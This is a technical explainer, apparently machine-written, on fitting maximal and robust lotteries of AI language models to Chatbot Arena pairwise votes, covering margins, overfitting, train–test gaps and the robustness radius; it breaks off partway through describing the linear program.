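# Overfitting when a mixture of AI models is chosen from human votes, and the effect of the robustness radius

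## What is fitted when a mixture of models is chosen from votes?

Public leaderboards compare AI language models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They usually turn these votes into a ranking. An alternative from voting theory is a mixture of models, or lottery, which gives each model a probability and draws one at random whenever somebody needs an answer. A short computation on a table of votes finds a mixture that no rival model beats on those votes. But the votes are a sample, so some of the patterns in them are due to chance. Fitting those chance patterns is called overfitting, and it tends to make the mixture do worse on new votes.

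*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured overfitting on several leaderboards. It also studied the robustness radius, a setting that hedges the mixture against changes in who votes.

### From votes to margins

Much of the data comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website also known as LMArena. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor to the site types a prompt and reads answers from two models side by side. The platform picks the models and labels them only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the site shows the models' names only after the vote.

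Voters use the last two buttons often. "Both are bad" took 17.1% of the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) worked with 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They counted 35% of the votes between unrelated models as ties, and 44% of those between two versions of the same model. Anyone who turns votes into numbers therefore has to decide how to count ties. Arena gives each side half a win, while the definition used by Khalaf and colleagues includes only votes with a winner. If A gets 50 votes, B gets 30 and 20 are ties, A leads by 20 votes out of 80 under their definition and by 20 out of 100 under Arena's.

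That lead, as a share of the votes, is the margin. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of votes in which model $i$ beat model $j$. Then

$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}},$$

with a margin of 0 for a pair that nobody has compared. A model that wins 80 votes out of 100 has a margin of 0.6. To get back from a margin to a win rate, halve it and add one half: $1/2 + M/2$, which for 0.6 gives 80%. A margin of 0 is a 50% win rate and a margin of −1 is a model that never wins.

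The margin matrix is the table of these numbers for every pair. Its diagonal is zero, and the entry for A against B is the negative of the entry for B against A. The 50% ceiling described below depends on this change of sign.

### What a ranking takes for granted

Arena's ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score and sets the log-odds that one beats another equal to the difference between their scores. Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C 80% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that A beats C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

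Real votes don't follow this rule exactly. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B, while Bakshi and colleagues calculate an expected 60.3% from the two models' results against shared opponents. The rule fails completely when the results form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 80% of the votes, no three scores can fit all three results, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. If every pair has the same number of votes, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split in each match-up instead of the actual 80–20.

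Majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. If three equal groups of people rank the models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) calls this aggregation-induced intransitivity. One person's choices can also form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons, a possibility that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists among the ways the Bradley–Terry assumption fails.

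Cycles probably don't matter much in Arena's pooled votes. Bakshi and colleagues report that statistical models built to capture cycles gain almost nothing in predicting votes they weren't fitted to.

Another objection to Bradley–Terry applies even when the votes contain no cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank the options by their average win rate. An option can therefore beat every other one head to head and still not come first. Suppose each pair gets the same number of votes, A beats both B and C with 51% of the votes, and B beats C with 90%. B then ranks first, because its average win rate is 69.5% and A's is 51%.

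### The mixture that no opponent beats

A maximal lottery avoids both problems because it works from the margins directly and never reduces a model to a score. The easiest way to define it is as a game, which Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, call the Condorcet game. A defender and an attacker each choose a model without seeing the other's choice, and a randomly drawn voter picks the better of the two. Either player may randomise. If the defender uses the mixture $p$ and the attacker uses the mixture $q$, the defender's expected margin is

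$$p^\top M q = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, q_j \, M_{ij},$$

and the defender's win rate is one half plus half of that.

A maximal lottery is the mixture $p$ that maximises this margin against its strongest attacker. An attacker who randomises gets an average of the results of single models, so some single model always does at least as well as any mixture. With 23 models, the defender therefore has only 23 opponents to check, and a linear program (a standard optimisation routine) finds the mixture with the best worst-case result against them.

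Whatever mixture the defender picks, the worst-case margin is at most zero, because the attacker can copy that mixture. When both players use the same mixture, every pair of models enters the sum twice, once as A against B and once as B against A, with the same weight and opposite signs. These terms cancel, so $p^\top M p = 0$.

The defender can also always reach a margin of zero. Let $v$ be the best margin the defender can guarantee. The attacker chooses from the same models with mirrored payoffs, so the attacker can also guarantee $v$, which limits the defender to at most $-v$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the most a player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the opponent can impose. Therefore $v = -v$, so $v = 0$.

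A mixture's worst-opponent win rate is its win rate against its strongest opponent, and it cannot exceed 50% on any matrix. A maximal lottery scores exactly 50% on the matrix it was fitted to, even if that matrix was filled by coin tosses, so the score carries no information when it is computed on the votes used for fitting.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that the maximal lottery is almost always unique, and that it gives probability 1 to an option that beats every other (a Condorcet winner). On the pooled Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues used, the lottery consists of one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brandl and colleagues also give a reason to prefer this rule to other ways of randomising. It is the only one that meets three conditions together: it picks any option that beats every other; when two separate electorates would both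 accept a lottery, their union accepts it too; and adding variants of one option leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged. The third condition is appealing on a leaderboard, where a company can enter several versions of the same model.

Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. Computer scientists later rediscovered it and called it the "game theory procedure" for elections and the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning.

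### Three models and two languages

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with three models and two groups of voters, English and Spanish. Every margin in the example is either +0.6 or −0.6. Each row below gives one model's margins against the three opponents.

| English votes | vs model 1 | vs model 2 | vs model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
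| Model 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

| Spanish votes | vs model 1 | vs model 2 | vs model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Model 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The tables differ only in the contest between model 1 and model 3. Among English voters, model 1 beats both rivals, so the maximal lottery is model 1 with probability 1. Its strongest opponent is a copy of itself, so it scores 50%. Among Spanish voters, the models form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives each of them probability 1/3. Against any single model, this mixture wins by a margin of 0.6 a third of the time, loses by the same margin a third of the time, and ties when it draws the same model. Its expected margin is therefore 0, and its score is again 50%.

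Each mixture is perfect on its own table but does poorly on the other. Spanish voters prefer model 3 to model 1 by 0.6, so model 1 alone has a worst-opponent win rate of 20% among them. Among English voters, the equal mixture's strongest opponent is model 1. The mixture's expected margin against it is (0 − 0.6 − 0.6)/3 = −0.4, which is a win rate of 30%.

(The Spanish cycle is steeper than consistent voters could produce. Someone who ranks the three models without ties can agree with at most two of the cycle's three verdicts, so the three win rates can add up to 200% at most. Here they add up to 240%. The example shows how the mathematics behaves, and nobody should read it as a portrait of an electorate.)

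Khalaf and colleagues pool the two groups by averaging their tables, weighted by each group's share of the votes. Only the contest between models 1 and 3 depends on the shares. With 51% English votes, model 1 leads model 3 by 0.012, beats every other model and gets probability 1. With 49%, model 1 trails model 3 by 0.012, the cycle returns, and the maximal lottery becomes about 49.5% model 1, 1% model 2 and 49.5% model 3. This large change in the probabilities makes only a tiny difference to the win rate. At either share, using the mixture computed for the other share gives a worst-opponent win rate of about 49.4%.

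### Thin counts and held-out votes

Real margins are calculated from finite numbers of votes, some of them very small. Khalaf and colleagues took a public release of about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025, kept 23 of its 53 models and grouped the votes by the four most common prompt languages. That left 37,109 votes. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so there were about 147 votes per pair overall, but only about 10 per pair in Chinese, the smallest group. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, there were 54 votes on English prompts and 5 on Chinese ones. Five votes are very little evidence of which model is better, because two equally good models would split them 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5% of the time.

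A common guard against this is Laplace smoothing, which adds imaginary votes to both sides of every pair before the margin is computed. This pulls the margin towards zero, most strongly when the pair has few votes. Khalaf and colleagues set the smoothing constant to 1, which adds one imaginary vote to each side. A 4–1 result becomes 5–2, and its margin drops from 0.6 to 0.43. An 80–20 result becomes 81–21, and its margin drops only from 0.6 to 0.59.

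Smoothing shrinks a lead but never reverses it, so if one model beats all the others in a single table of counts, it still does after smoothing, and the maximal lottery is unchanged. Smoothing can change the mixture only where there is a cycle, or where the method averages separate tables for several groups and the shrinking changes which group's margin dominates. The 50% score on the fitting votes also stays the same, because swapping two models still flips the sign of their smoothed margin.

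To judge a mixture's quality, an analyst needs votes that were not used to choose it. Khalaf and colleagues fit the mixture to 80% of the votes, then score it on a margin matrix built from the held-out 20%. The train–test gap is the win rate on the fitting votes minus the win rate on the held-out votes, in percentage points. A mixture with win rates of 50% and 46%, respectively, has a gap of 4 points.

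In the two-language example the gaps would be 20 and 30 points, but there the two sets of votes come from different populations. A random split draws both sets from the same population. Even then, the gap is never negative for a plain maximal lottery scored against its strongest opponent, so no negative gaps offset the positive ones. The lottery scores 50% on the fitting votes by construction and at most 50% on the held-out votes, because an opponent can copy the mixture there too. The gap is positive unless the mixture is also a maximal lottery for the held-out votes, as when the same model beats all the others in both sets.

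## Why does a mixture do worse on votes it was not fitted to?

A mixture's true score is the worst-opponent win rate it would have if the same kinds of people cast unlimited votes. Nobody can observe this score, but it lies between the mixture's scores on the fitting votes and the held-out votes. It therefore splits the train–test gap into two parts, which have different causes.

Write $W(p, M)$ for the worst-opponent win rate of mixture $p$ on margin matrix $M$. Let $\hat M$ hold the margins from the fitting votes, $\tilde M$ those from the held-out votes and $M$ those of the whole population, and let $\hat p$ be the fitted mixture. Then

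$$W(\hat p, \hat M) - W(\hat p, \tilde M) = \underbrace{W(\hat p, \hat M) - W(\hat p, M)}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{W(\hat p, M) - W(\hat p, \tilde M)}_{\text{test shortfall}}.$$

Suppose a mixture scores 50% on the fitting votes and 45% on the held-out votes, and its true score is 48%. The 5-point gap is made up of 2 points of optimism (the fitting score minus the true score) and 3 points of test shortfall (the true score minus the held-out score). Optimism comes from choosing the mixture on noisy votes. The held-out votes are also noisy, which causes the test shortfall, and this would appear even if the choice had been perfect.

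### Optimism: choosing what was lucky

Anyone who picks the option with the best record tends to pick one whose record is partly luck. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Each option $i$ has a true value $v_i$ and an estimate $\hat v_i$ that is right on average. Let $s$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

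$$\hat v_s - v_s \;\ge\; \hat v_s - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $s$. The last expression averages zero because chance does not affect which option is truly best. So, on average, the estimate for the selected option is too high or at best correct.

The size of the error depends on how many options compete and how noisy their estimates are. With equally good options and independent normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. To put that in votes, suppose ten equally good models each face the same opponent 117 times and truly tie with it. The standard deviation of each win rate is about 4.6 points, so the best record of the ten will average about 57%. The curse weakens when the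 options really differ, because luck then changes the choice less often. (Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, replaced the figures they had given for that case, but the pattern survived.)

The effect can be large when there is little data. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh ones by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These loops reuse the same items every round, so the figures don't carry over to a mixture fitted once. For changes accepted in the first round, before any reuse, the gain measured on 16 items was too high by 9.1 points on average. The theory gave 9.0, though it missed by several points in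 individual settings.

Maximal lotteries differ from these cases in one respect. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues show in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) that usually, on average, the score on the fitting data is at least as high as the best true score any decision could achieve, which is at least as high as the true score of the chosen decision. Part of the disappointment therefore usually comes from overestimating the decision's value. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decisions themselves may be perfectly good even when the estimates of their value are wrong.

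For a plain maximal lottery, the first two numbers in the ordering are both 50%, so its optimism is the gap between the second and the third, which is also its regret. If its true score is 48%, it is 2 points worse than the best available mixture.

### A few votes can move half the probability

The example with English and Spanish voters shows how chance results lead to a worse mixture. Let $\alpha$ be the English share of the votes. Pooling leaves model 1's lead over model 2 and model 2's lead over model 3 at 0.6. Model 1's margin over model 3 is

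$$0.6\alpha - 0.6(1-\alpha) = 0.6(2\alpha - 1),$$

which is positive when $\alpha$ is above 1/2. Model 1 then beats both rivals and gets all the probability.

When $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the three models form a cycle. To be safe against all three, a mixture must tie with each of them. It ties with model 2 only if models 1 and 3 have equal probability, because model 1 gains 0.6 against model 2 and model 3 loses 0.6. It ties with model 1 only if $0.6\,p_2 = 0.6(1-2\alpha)\,p_3$, since model 2's loss to model 1 has to cancel model 3's win. With probabilities that add up to 1, this gives

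$$p = \frac{(1,\; 1-2\alpha,\; 1)}{3-2\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ rises towards 1/2, the mixture approaches half model 1 and half model 3. Just past 1/2, it is model 1 alone, so half the probability has jumped from model 3 to model 1. At exactly 1/2, models 1 and 3 tie, and every mixture of the two that gives model 1 at least half the probability is a maximal lottery. Because all these mixtures are equally optimal at the tie, a tiny change in the margins around it can move the solution from one end of the range to the other.

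Chance can push the fit across this line. Suppose the true English share is 55%. Model 1 then beats model 3 by 0.06, or 53% to 47%, and the right answer is model 1 alone. Now suppose the fitting data contain 117 votes between the two. Model 3 will win the majority of them about one time in four. If it wins 61 to 56, and the other two margins match their true values exactly, the fitted mixture is about 48% model 1, 3% model 2 and 48% model 3. In the population, model 1 beats this mixture by 0.05, so the mixture's true score is 47.5% and its optimism is 2.5 points. The other three times out of four, the fit gives model 1 alone and the optimism is zero. The average optimism is roughly 0.7 points.

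*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), which proposed a similar mixture for comparing AI agents, calls its continuity property "quite weak". A mixture that is unbeatable on one matrix is only slightly beatable on a nearby one, but the unbeatable mixture for the nearby matrix can be very different.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that if no payoff in the estimated game is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then at an equilibrium of that game no player could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ in the true game by switching strategy. One $\varepsilon$ covers the error in the player's current payoff, and the other covers the error in the payoff after switching. For a maximal lottery the first error is zero, because its margin against a copy of itself is exactly zero in both games. Its true worst margin is therefore at least $-\varepsilon$,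 and its optimism in win-rate terms is at most $\varepsilon/2$.

The bound is loose in practice. Among 253 pairs with 117 votes each, the largest error in any margin is typically around 0.28, so the bound allows up to 14 points of optimism. Optimism would reach that level only if the largest error fell where it had the most effect.

Adding a penalty to the game can also prevent the jump itself. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) gives each player a penalty, for example for concentrating probability on few models. The equilibrium is then unique, and it moves by no more than the change in the margins divided by a constant that measures the penalty's strength. Without a penalty, that constant is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The table below shows the two-language example with a mild penalty of 0.05 times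 the sum of the squared probabilities. Each cell gives the probabilities of models 1, 2 and 3 in percent.

| English share | Maximal lottery | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45.5 / 9.1 / 45.5 | 48.0 / 9.5 / 42.5 |
| 49% | 49.5 / 1.0 / 49.5 | 53.1 / 1.6 / 45.3 |
| 51% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 56.0 / 0 / 44.0 |
| 60% | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

The penalised mixture barely changes between 49% and 51%, but this stability makes it slightly suboptimal. At 51%, its worst-opponent win rate is 49.7%. Errors in the margins also still affect a smooth mixture. Ma and colleagues stress this, and most of their method aims to estimate the margins better.

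### Test shortfall: the strongest opponent on a small sample

Votes kept out of the fitting can't have influenced the choice of mixture, so their random errors are independent of the errors that shaped it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) explains that splitting the data this way removes the winner's curse if the estimates used for testing are right on average, but can fail if they come from a predictive model with systematic errors. In the paper's simulation of matching refugees to cities, no policy could beat random assignment, yet the standard model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of about 60%. Held-out margins are safer because they come from simple vote counts and, without smoothing, each one is right on average.

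The problem arises when the analyst looks for the strongest opponent. For example, a model that truly ties with its only rival might be tested on a single held-out vote. If it wins the vote, its strongest opponent is a copy of itself and it scores 50%. If it loses, its strongest opponent is the rival and it scores 0%. The average is 25%, below the true score of 50%, because bad luck against the rival lowers the score but good luck can't raise it above 50%.

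The same thing happens with any mixture and any number of opponents. Let $m_j$ be the mixture's true margin against opponent $j$, let $\tilde m_j$ be the measured one, and let $k$ be the opponent that is truly strongest. The lowest measured margin can't be higher than the measured margin against $k$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j \tilde m_j\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\tilde m_k] = m_k = \min_j m_j.$$

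This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of a minimum is never above the minimum of the averages. The measured score can exceed the true one on a lucky split, but not on average.

Other fields have found the same bias in measures that, like the worst-opponent win rate, take the best or worst of several noisy results. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines measures of how unevenly a system performs across social groups, such as the difference between the best and worst group. Noise widens that difference, so these measures exaggerate the unevenness, especially when some groups are small, and can show a disparity even when the system performs equally well for every group. In game theory, *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) notes that exploitability, the most a player could gain by changing strategy,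 is biased when the maximum is taken over sampled payoffs.

### What 117 and 29 votes per pair can produce

Khalaf and colleagues have few enough votes per pair for the test shortfall to matter. Their 80/20 split leaves about 117 votes for fitting and 29 for testing for each of the 253 pairs.

Take one model, fixed in advance, that truly ties with two rivals and beats the other 20 so easily that none of them ever looks like its strongest opponent. Assume that every pair has the same number of votes, that the errors in the margins are independent and normal, and that nobody smooths the counts. With $n$ votes per pair, the margin between tied models has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The strongest opponent is whichever does best out of the two rivals and the model's own copy, whose margin is always zero. The expected worst margin is then

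$$-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\right) \approx -\frac{0.681}{\sqrt n}.$$

Half of this is the shortfall in win rate. The model's measured score averages 46.9% with 117 votes per pair and 43.7% with 29, although its true score is 50% in both cases. The model was not fitted to any votes, yet it shows a train–test gap of about 3 points, only because the test set is smaller. If the two sets were the same size, both scores would be too low by the same amount on average, so there would be no average gap.

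A fitted maximal lottery scores exactly 50% on the votes it was fitted to, so its gap is larger. Suppose the two rivals also tie with each other. The winner of each pairing among the three top models in the fitting votes is then a coin toss. In six of the eight possible outcomes, one model beats both others and the maximal lottery is that model alone. Its held-out score averages 43.7%, a gap of 6.3 points. In the other two outcomes, the votes form a cycle and the lottery mixes all three models. Mixing averages out some of the noise in the held-out votes, so the gap is smaller, between 4.5 and 6.3 points. The average gap over all eight outcomes is about 6 points.

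None of these 6 points is optimism. The three models are equally good, so every mixture of them has a true score of 50% and the regret is zero. A model fixed in advance would average 46.9% on the fitting votes, and luck in those votes raises the fitting score to 50%. But this only cancels the downward bias from taking the minimum on the fitting votes, and nothing cancels that bias on the held-out votes.

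When the top models differ, optimism appears and the test shortfall shrinks. The next table applies the same assumptions to the simplest case, where two models have 117 fitting votes and 29 test votes between them. The fit chooses whichever model won more of the fitting votes.

| True win rate of the better model | Chance of choosing the worse one | Average optimism (points) | Average test shortfall (points) |
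|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no worse model | 0 | 3.7 |
| 52.5% | 29% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 55% | 14% | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Average optimism peaks at about 0.8 points, when the better model's true win rate is around 53.5%. With a smaller lead, choosing the wrong model makes little difference, and with a larger one it rarely happens. In every row the test shortfall is the larger part. This shortfall grows with the number of close rivals. For example, on 29 votes per pair, a fixed model that ties with five rivals would average 39.2%. More close rivals also create more chances for the fitting votes to be misleading, so optimism on a real leaderboard with 23 models could well be higher than in this table.

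Khalaf and colleagues measured a gap of roughly 6 points for the plain maximal lottery on these votes. The calculation shows that noise in the test could produce a gap of that size with no loss of quality, but it doesn't show that this happened. The real counts are uneven (86 votes between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, but 190 between Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Maverick), and nobody knows how many models truly tie at the top. Smoothing the pooled test counts by adding one imaginary vote to each side would reduce the 6.3 points for a single model to about 5.9. Smoothing each language separately before averaging would reduce it to about 5.2, because the Chinese table has only about two test votes per pair and smoothing halves its margins.

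Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate of the gap less noisy, but the average still includes the test shortfall. Bootstrap corrections can estimate that shortfall, though they have their own complications.

### When the voters themselves change

Everything so far assumes that the fitting votes and the held-out votes come from the same population. If the population changes in between, that change can lower the held-out score even without sampling error.

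Arena's voters have changed a lot. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the English share of Arena's prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Random sampling changes the share far less. In the data of Khalaf and colleagues, 70.5% of the votes are on English prompts, and the share in a random test set of a fifth of the votes would typically differ from that by about half a percentage point.

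People also change how they vote. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.5 to 3.75 points a month across the prompt languages they could identify. Khalaf and colleagues exclude these votes from their margins, so such a rise need not change any margin. But it leaves fewer votes with a winner, and those votes come from a different selection of prompts.

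Collecting more votes from the same population reduces sampling noise but does not protect a mixture against a real change in that population. In the two-language example, model 1 alone is the right choice while English voters are in the majority. If their share falls to 40%, model 3 beats model 1 by 0.12, and model 1's worst-opponent win rate drops to 44%. Sampling noise, in contrast, shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes per pair would halve the test shortfall in the tied example.

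The design of a test can also separate overfitting from the effect of changes in voters over time. A random split mixes early and late votes in both sets, so any change over time affects both alike and adds nothing systematic to the gap between them. The 6-point gap that Khalaf and colleagues report comes from such a split, so it measures only optimism and test shortfall. A mixture fitted to one season's votes and used in the next would also be affected by the change in voters.

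## How does the robustness radius change the mixture?

A plain maximal lottery treats the observed group weights as exact. If 55% of the votes come from English prompts, it is the best mixture for an electorate that is 55% English, but it may not be the best if the next electorate is 45% English. Khalaf and colleagues hedge against such errors with what they call a robust lottery, the mixture that does best when an imaginary adversary can change the weights. The robustness radius ρ sets how much weight the adversary can move.

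### From one table to a set of tables

The method starts with a separate margin matrix for each group, $M^{(1)}, \dots, M^{(K)}$. Weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, which are never negative and add up to 1, combine them into a single matrix:

$$M(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k M^{(k)}.$$

The observed weights $w_0$ are the groups' shares of the votes. In the Arena data they are 70.5% English, 13.0% Polish, 9.5% Russian and 6.9% Chinese. The adversary can replace them with any weights that satisfy

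$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_k - w_{0,k}| \le \rho.$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance, which is the share of weight that has to move to turn one set of weights into the other. The sum is halved because it counts every move twice, once where the weight leaves and once where it arrives. With ρ = 0.05, the adversary could move 5 percentage points from English to Chinese, raising the Chinese share from 6.9% to 11.9%.

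The matrices $M(w)$ for all the permitted weights make up the ambiguity set. A mixture's robust value is its worst margin over every matrix in this set and every opponent $j$:

$$V(p) = \min_{w}\, \min_{j}\, \big(p^\top M(w)\big)_j.$$

The robust lottery is the mixture with the highest robust value.

Khalaf and colleagues show that only this definition meets three requirements. If the ambiguity set holds only one matrix, the score must be the ordinary worst-case margin. If an analyst can't decide between two ambiguity sets, the score must be the lower of the two scores. A small change in the set must not make the score jump. Most of the pessimism comes from the second requirement. An analyst who would rather average over the plausible weights than prepare for the worst of them has a reason to reject that requirement, and therefore the method.

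At ρ = 0 the adversary can't change the group weights, so the robust lottery is the maximal lottery on $M(w_0)$. This is close to pooling the votes, but $M(w_0)$ uses the overall language shares for every pair of models, while pooling uses each pair's own shares. For example, 54 of the 86 votes between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 are on English prompts, so English counts for 63% of that margin in the pooled votes and 70.5% in $M(w_0)$. The pooled matrix equals $M(w_0)$ only if every pair has the same mix of languages.

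At ρ = 1 the adversary can choose any weights at all. It can always do the most damage by putting all the weight on one group, because an average is never below its lowest component. The robust lottery therefore maximises its worst-opponent win rate in the group where that rate is lowest. The observed shares no longer matter, so the 2,565 Chinese votes count for as much as the 26,172 English ones. In the January 2026 version of their study, Khalaf and colleagues report that this changes the Arena mixture from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone to 36.3% Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% DeepSeek R1, 27.4% an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% Claude Opus 4.

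The guarantee still cannot exceed 50%, but it can now be lower, because the adversary also chooses the weights and the other side does not. A larger radius ρ gives the adversary more choices, so the guarantee cannot rise as ρ grows.

Unlike a plain maximal lottery, a robust lottery can score less than 50% on the votes used to fit it. The train–test gap can therefore shrink because this score has dropped, even if the score on held-out votes has not improved.

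The adversary can change only the weights. The method treats each group's margins as exact, even when a margin is based on five votes, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover noise in the vote counts.

### The penalty on disagreement

It is easiest to see what the radius does by fixing a mixture and one opponent. Let $s_k$ be the mixture's margin against that opponent in group $k$, and let $\bar s$ be the average of these margins at the observed weights. Moving a small amount of weight from one group to another changes the average by that amount times the difference between the two groups' margins. The most damaging move is therefore from the group with the best margin to the group with the worst. If the best group has at least ρ of the weight, the adversary can make its whole move this way, and the worst case is

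$$\bar s - \rho\,\big(\max_k s_k - \min_k s_k\big).$$

The worst case is the average margin minus ρ times the range between the best and worst group.

The formula holds for every opponent if ρ is no larger than the smallest group's share. Khalaf and colleagues also require ρ to be at most one minus the largest share, but this follows from the first condition, because the other groups' shares add up to at least the smallest share. For the Arena languages, the limit is the Chinese share, about 0.07. But against an opponent for which English is the best group, the formula holds until ρ reaches 0.705.

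Beyond the limit, the adversary has taken all the weight from the best group and starts taking it from the next best. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that prepare for the worst plausible data distribution, gives the general result. In terms of margins, the adversary moves a total weight of ρ from the groups with the highest margins to the worst group.

Suppose a mixture's margins against some opponent are +0.20 in Chinese, +0.05 in English, 0 in Russian and −0.10 in Polish. With the Arena shares, the average is 0.036. At ρ = 0.05 the worst case is 0.036 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.021. At ρ = 0.2 the worst case is −0.004, not the −0.024 that the same formula would give, because the adversary can move only 6.9 points of weight from Chinese to Polish. It has to take the other 13.1 from English, where each point moved lowers the average by half as much. At ρ = 1 the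 worst case is the Polish margin, −0.10.

For small radii, then, the robust lottery maximises

$$\min_j \Big[\bar s_j - \rho\,\big(\max_k s_{jk} - \min_k s_{jk}\big)\Big],$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the mixture's margin against opponent $j$ in group $k$. The range is zero when all groups agree about a contest and grows as they disagree, so the second term is a penalty on disagreement. For example, suppose one mixture ties with its strongest opponent on average but has a range of 0.4 between groups, while another loses by 0.01 with a range of 0.1. At ρ = 0 the mixture that ties is better. At ρ = 0.05 its score is −0.020 and the other's is −0.015, so the preference reverses. The two are level at ρ = 0.033.

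The same trade-off appears beyond voting. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that, for a broad class of ambiguity sets, optimising for the worst case within a small radius is nearly the same as optimising the average with a penalty on spread. Spread matters because a small change in the weights can move an average a long way when the values being averaged are far apart.

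The choice of ambiguity set determines how the penalty measures spread. Total variation gives the range, while Gotoh and colleagues find that a large family of smoother distances gives the standard deviation. If the adversary must keep a fixed fraction of the original weights but can reassign the rest freely, the penalty is the average margin minus the worst group's margin.

These differences matter when some groups are small. The standard deviation weights each group by its share, so an extreme margin among the Chinese votes, which are 6.9% of the total, has a limited effect. The range ignores group size, and the smallest groups have the noisiest margins. Suppose two models truly tie in all four languages, and the 117 fitting votes between them split by language in the overall proportions. That gives about 83 English, 15 Polish, 11 Russian and 8 Chinese votes. Under a normal approximation,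 chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.55 between the highest and lowest of the four margins, or a little under 0.5 after smoothing. The penalty for this gap is the same as for a real disagreement of that size between languages.

That could help against overfitting. A mixture of several models averages out some of the errors in their margins, so it tends to have a smaller range than a single model. The penalty therefore favors spreading the probability across models even where the groups truly agree. But the remedy is indirect, because the penalty applies equally to noisy and accurate margins, and some mixtures will have a small range by luck.

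### The linear program

Finding the robust lottery looks harder than finding a maximal lottery, because there are infinitely many permitted weights. Khalaf and colleagues use duality, a standard way of replacing a minimisation with an equivalent maximisation, to turn the problem into a single linear program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & t \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i p_i = 1, \quad p_i \ge 0, \\
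& t \le \mu_j + \textstyle\sum_k w_{0,k}\,\gamma_{jk} - 2\rho\lambda_j, \\
& \mu_j + \gamma_{jk} \le s_{jk}, \\
& -\lambda_j \le \gamma_{jk} \le \lambda_j, \quad \lambda_j \ge 0,
\end{aligned}
$$

for every model $i$, opponent $j$ and group $k$. The margins $s_{jk} = (p^\top M^{(k)})_j$ are linear in the probabilities, as a linear program requires. The other variables have a simple meaning if one reads $\mu_j + \gamma_{jk}$ as the credit that the mixture gets for its result against opponent $j$ in group $k$.

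- The constraints on $p$ make it a valid mixture, with probabilities that add up to 1.
- The constraint on $\mu_j + \gamma_{jk}$ stops the credit from exceeding the actual margin in that group.
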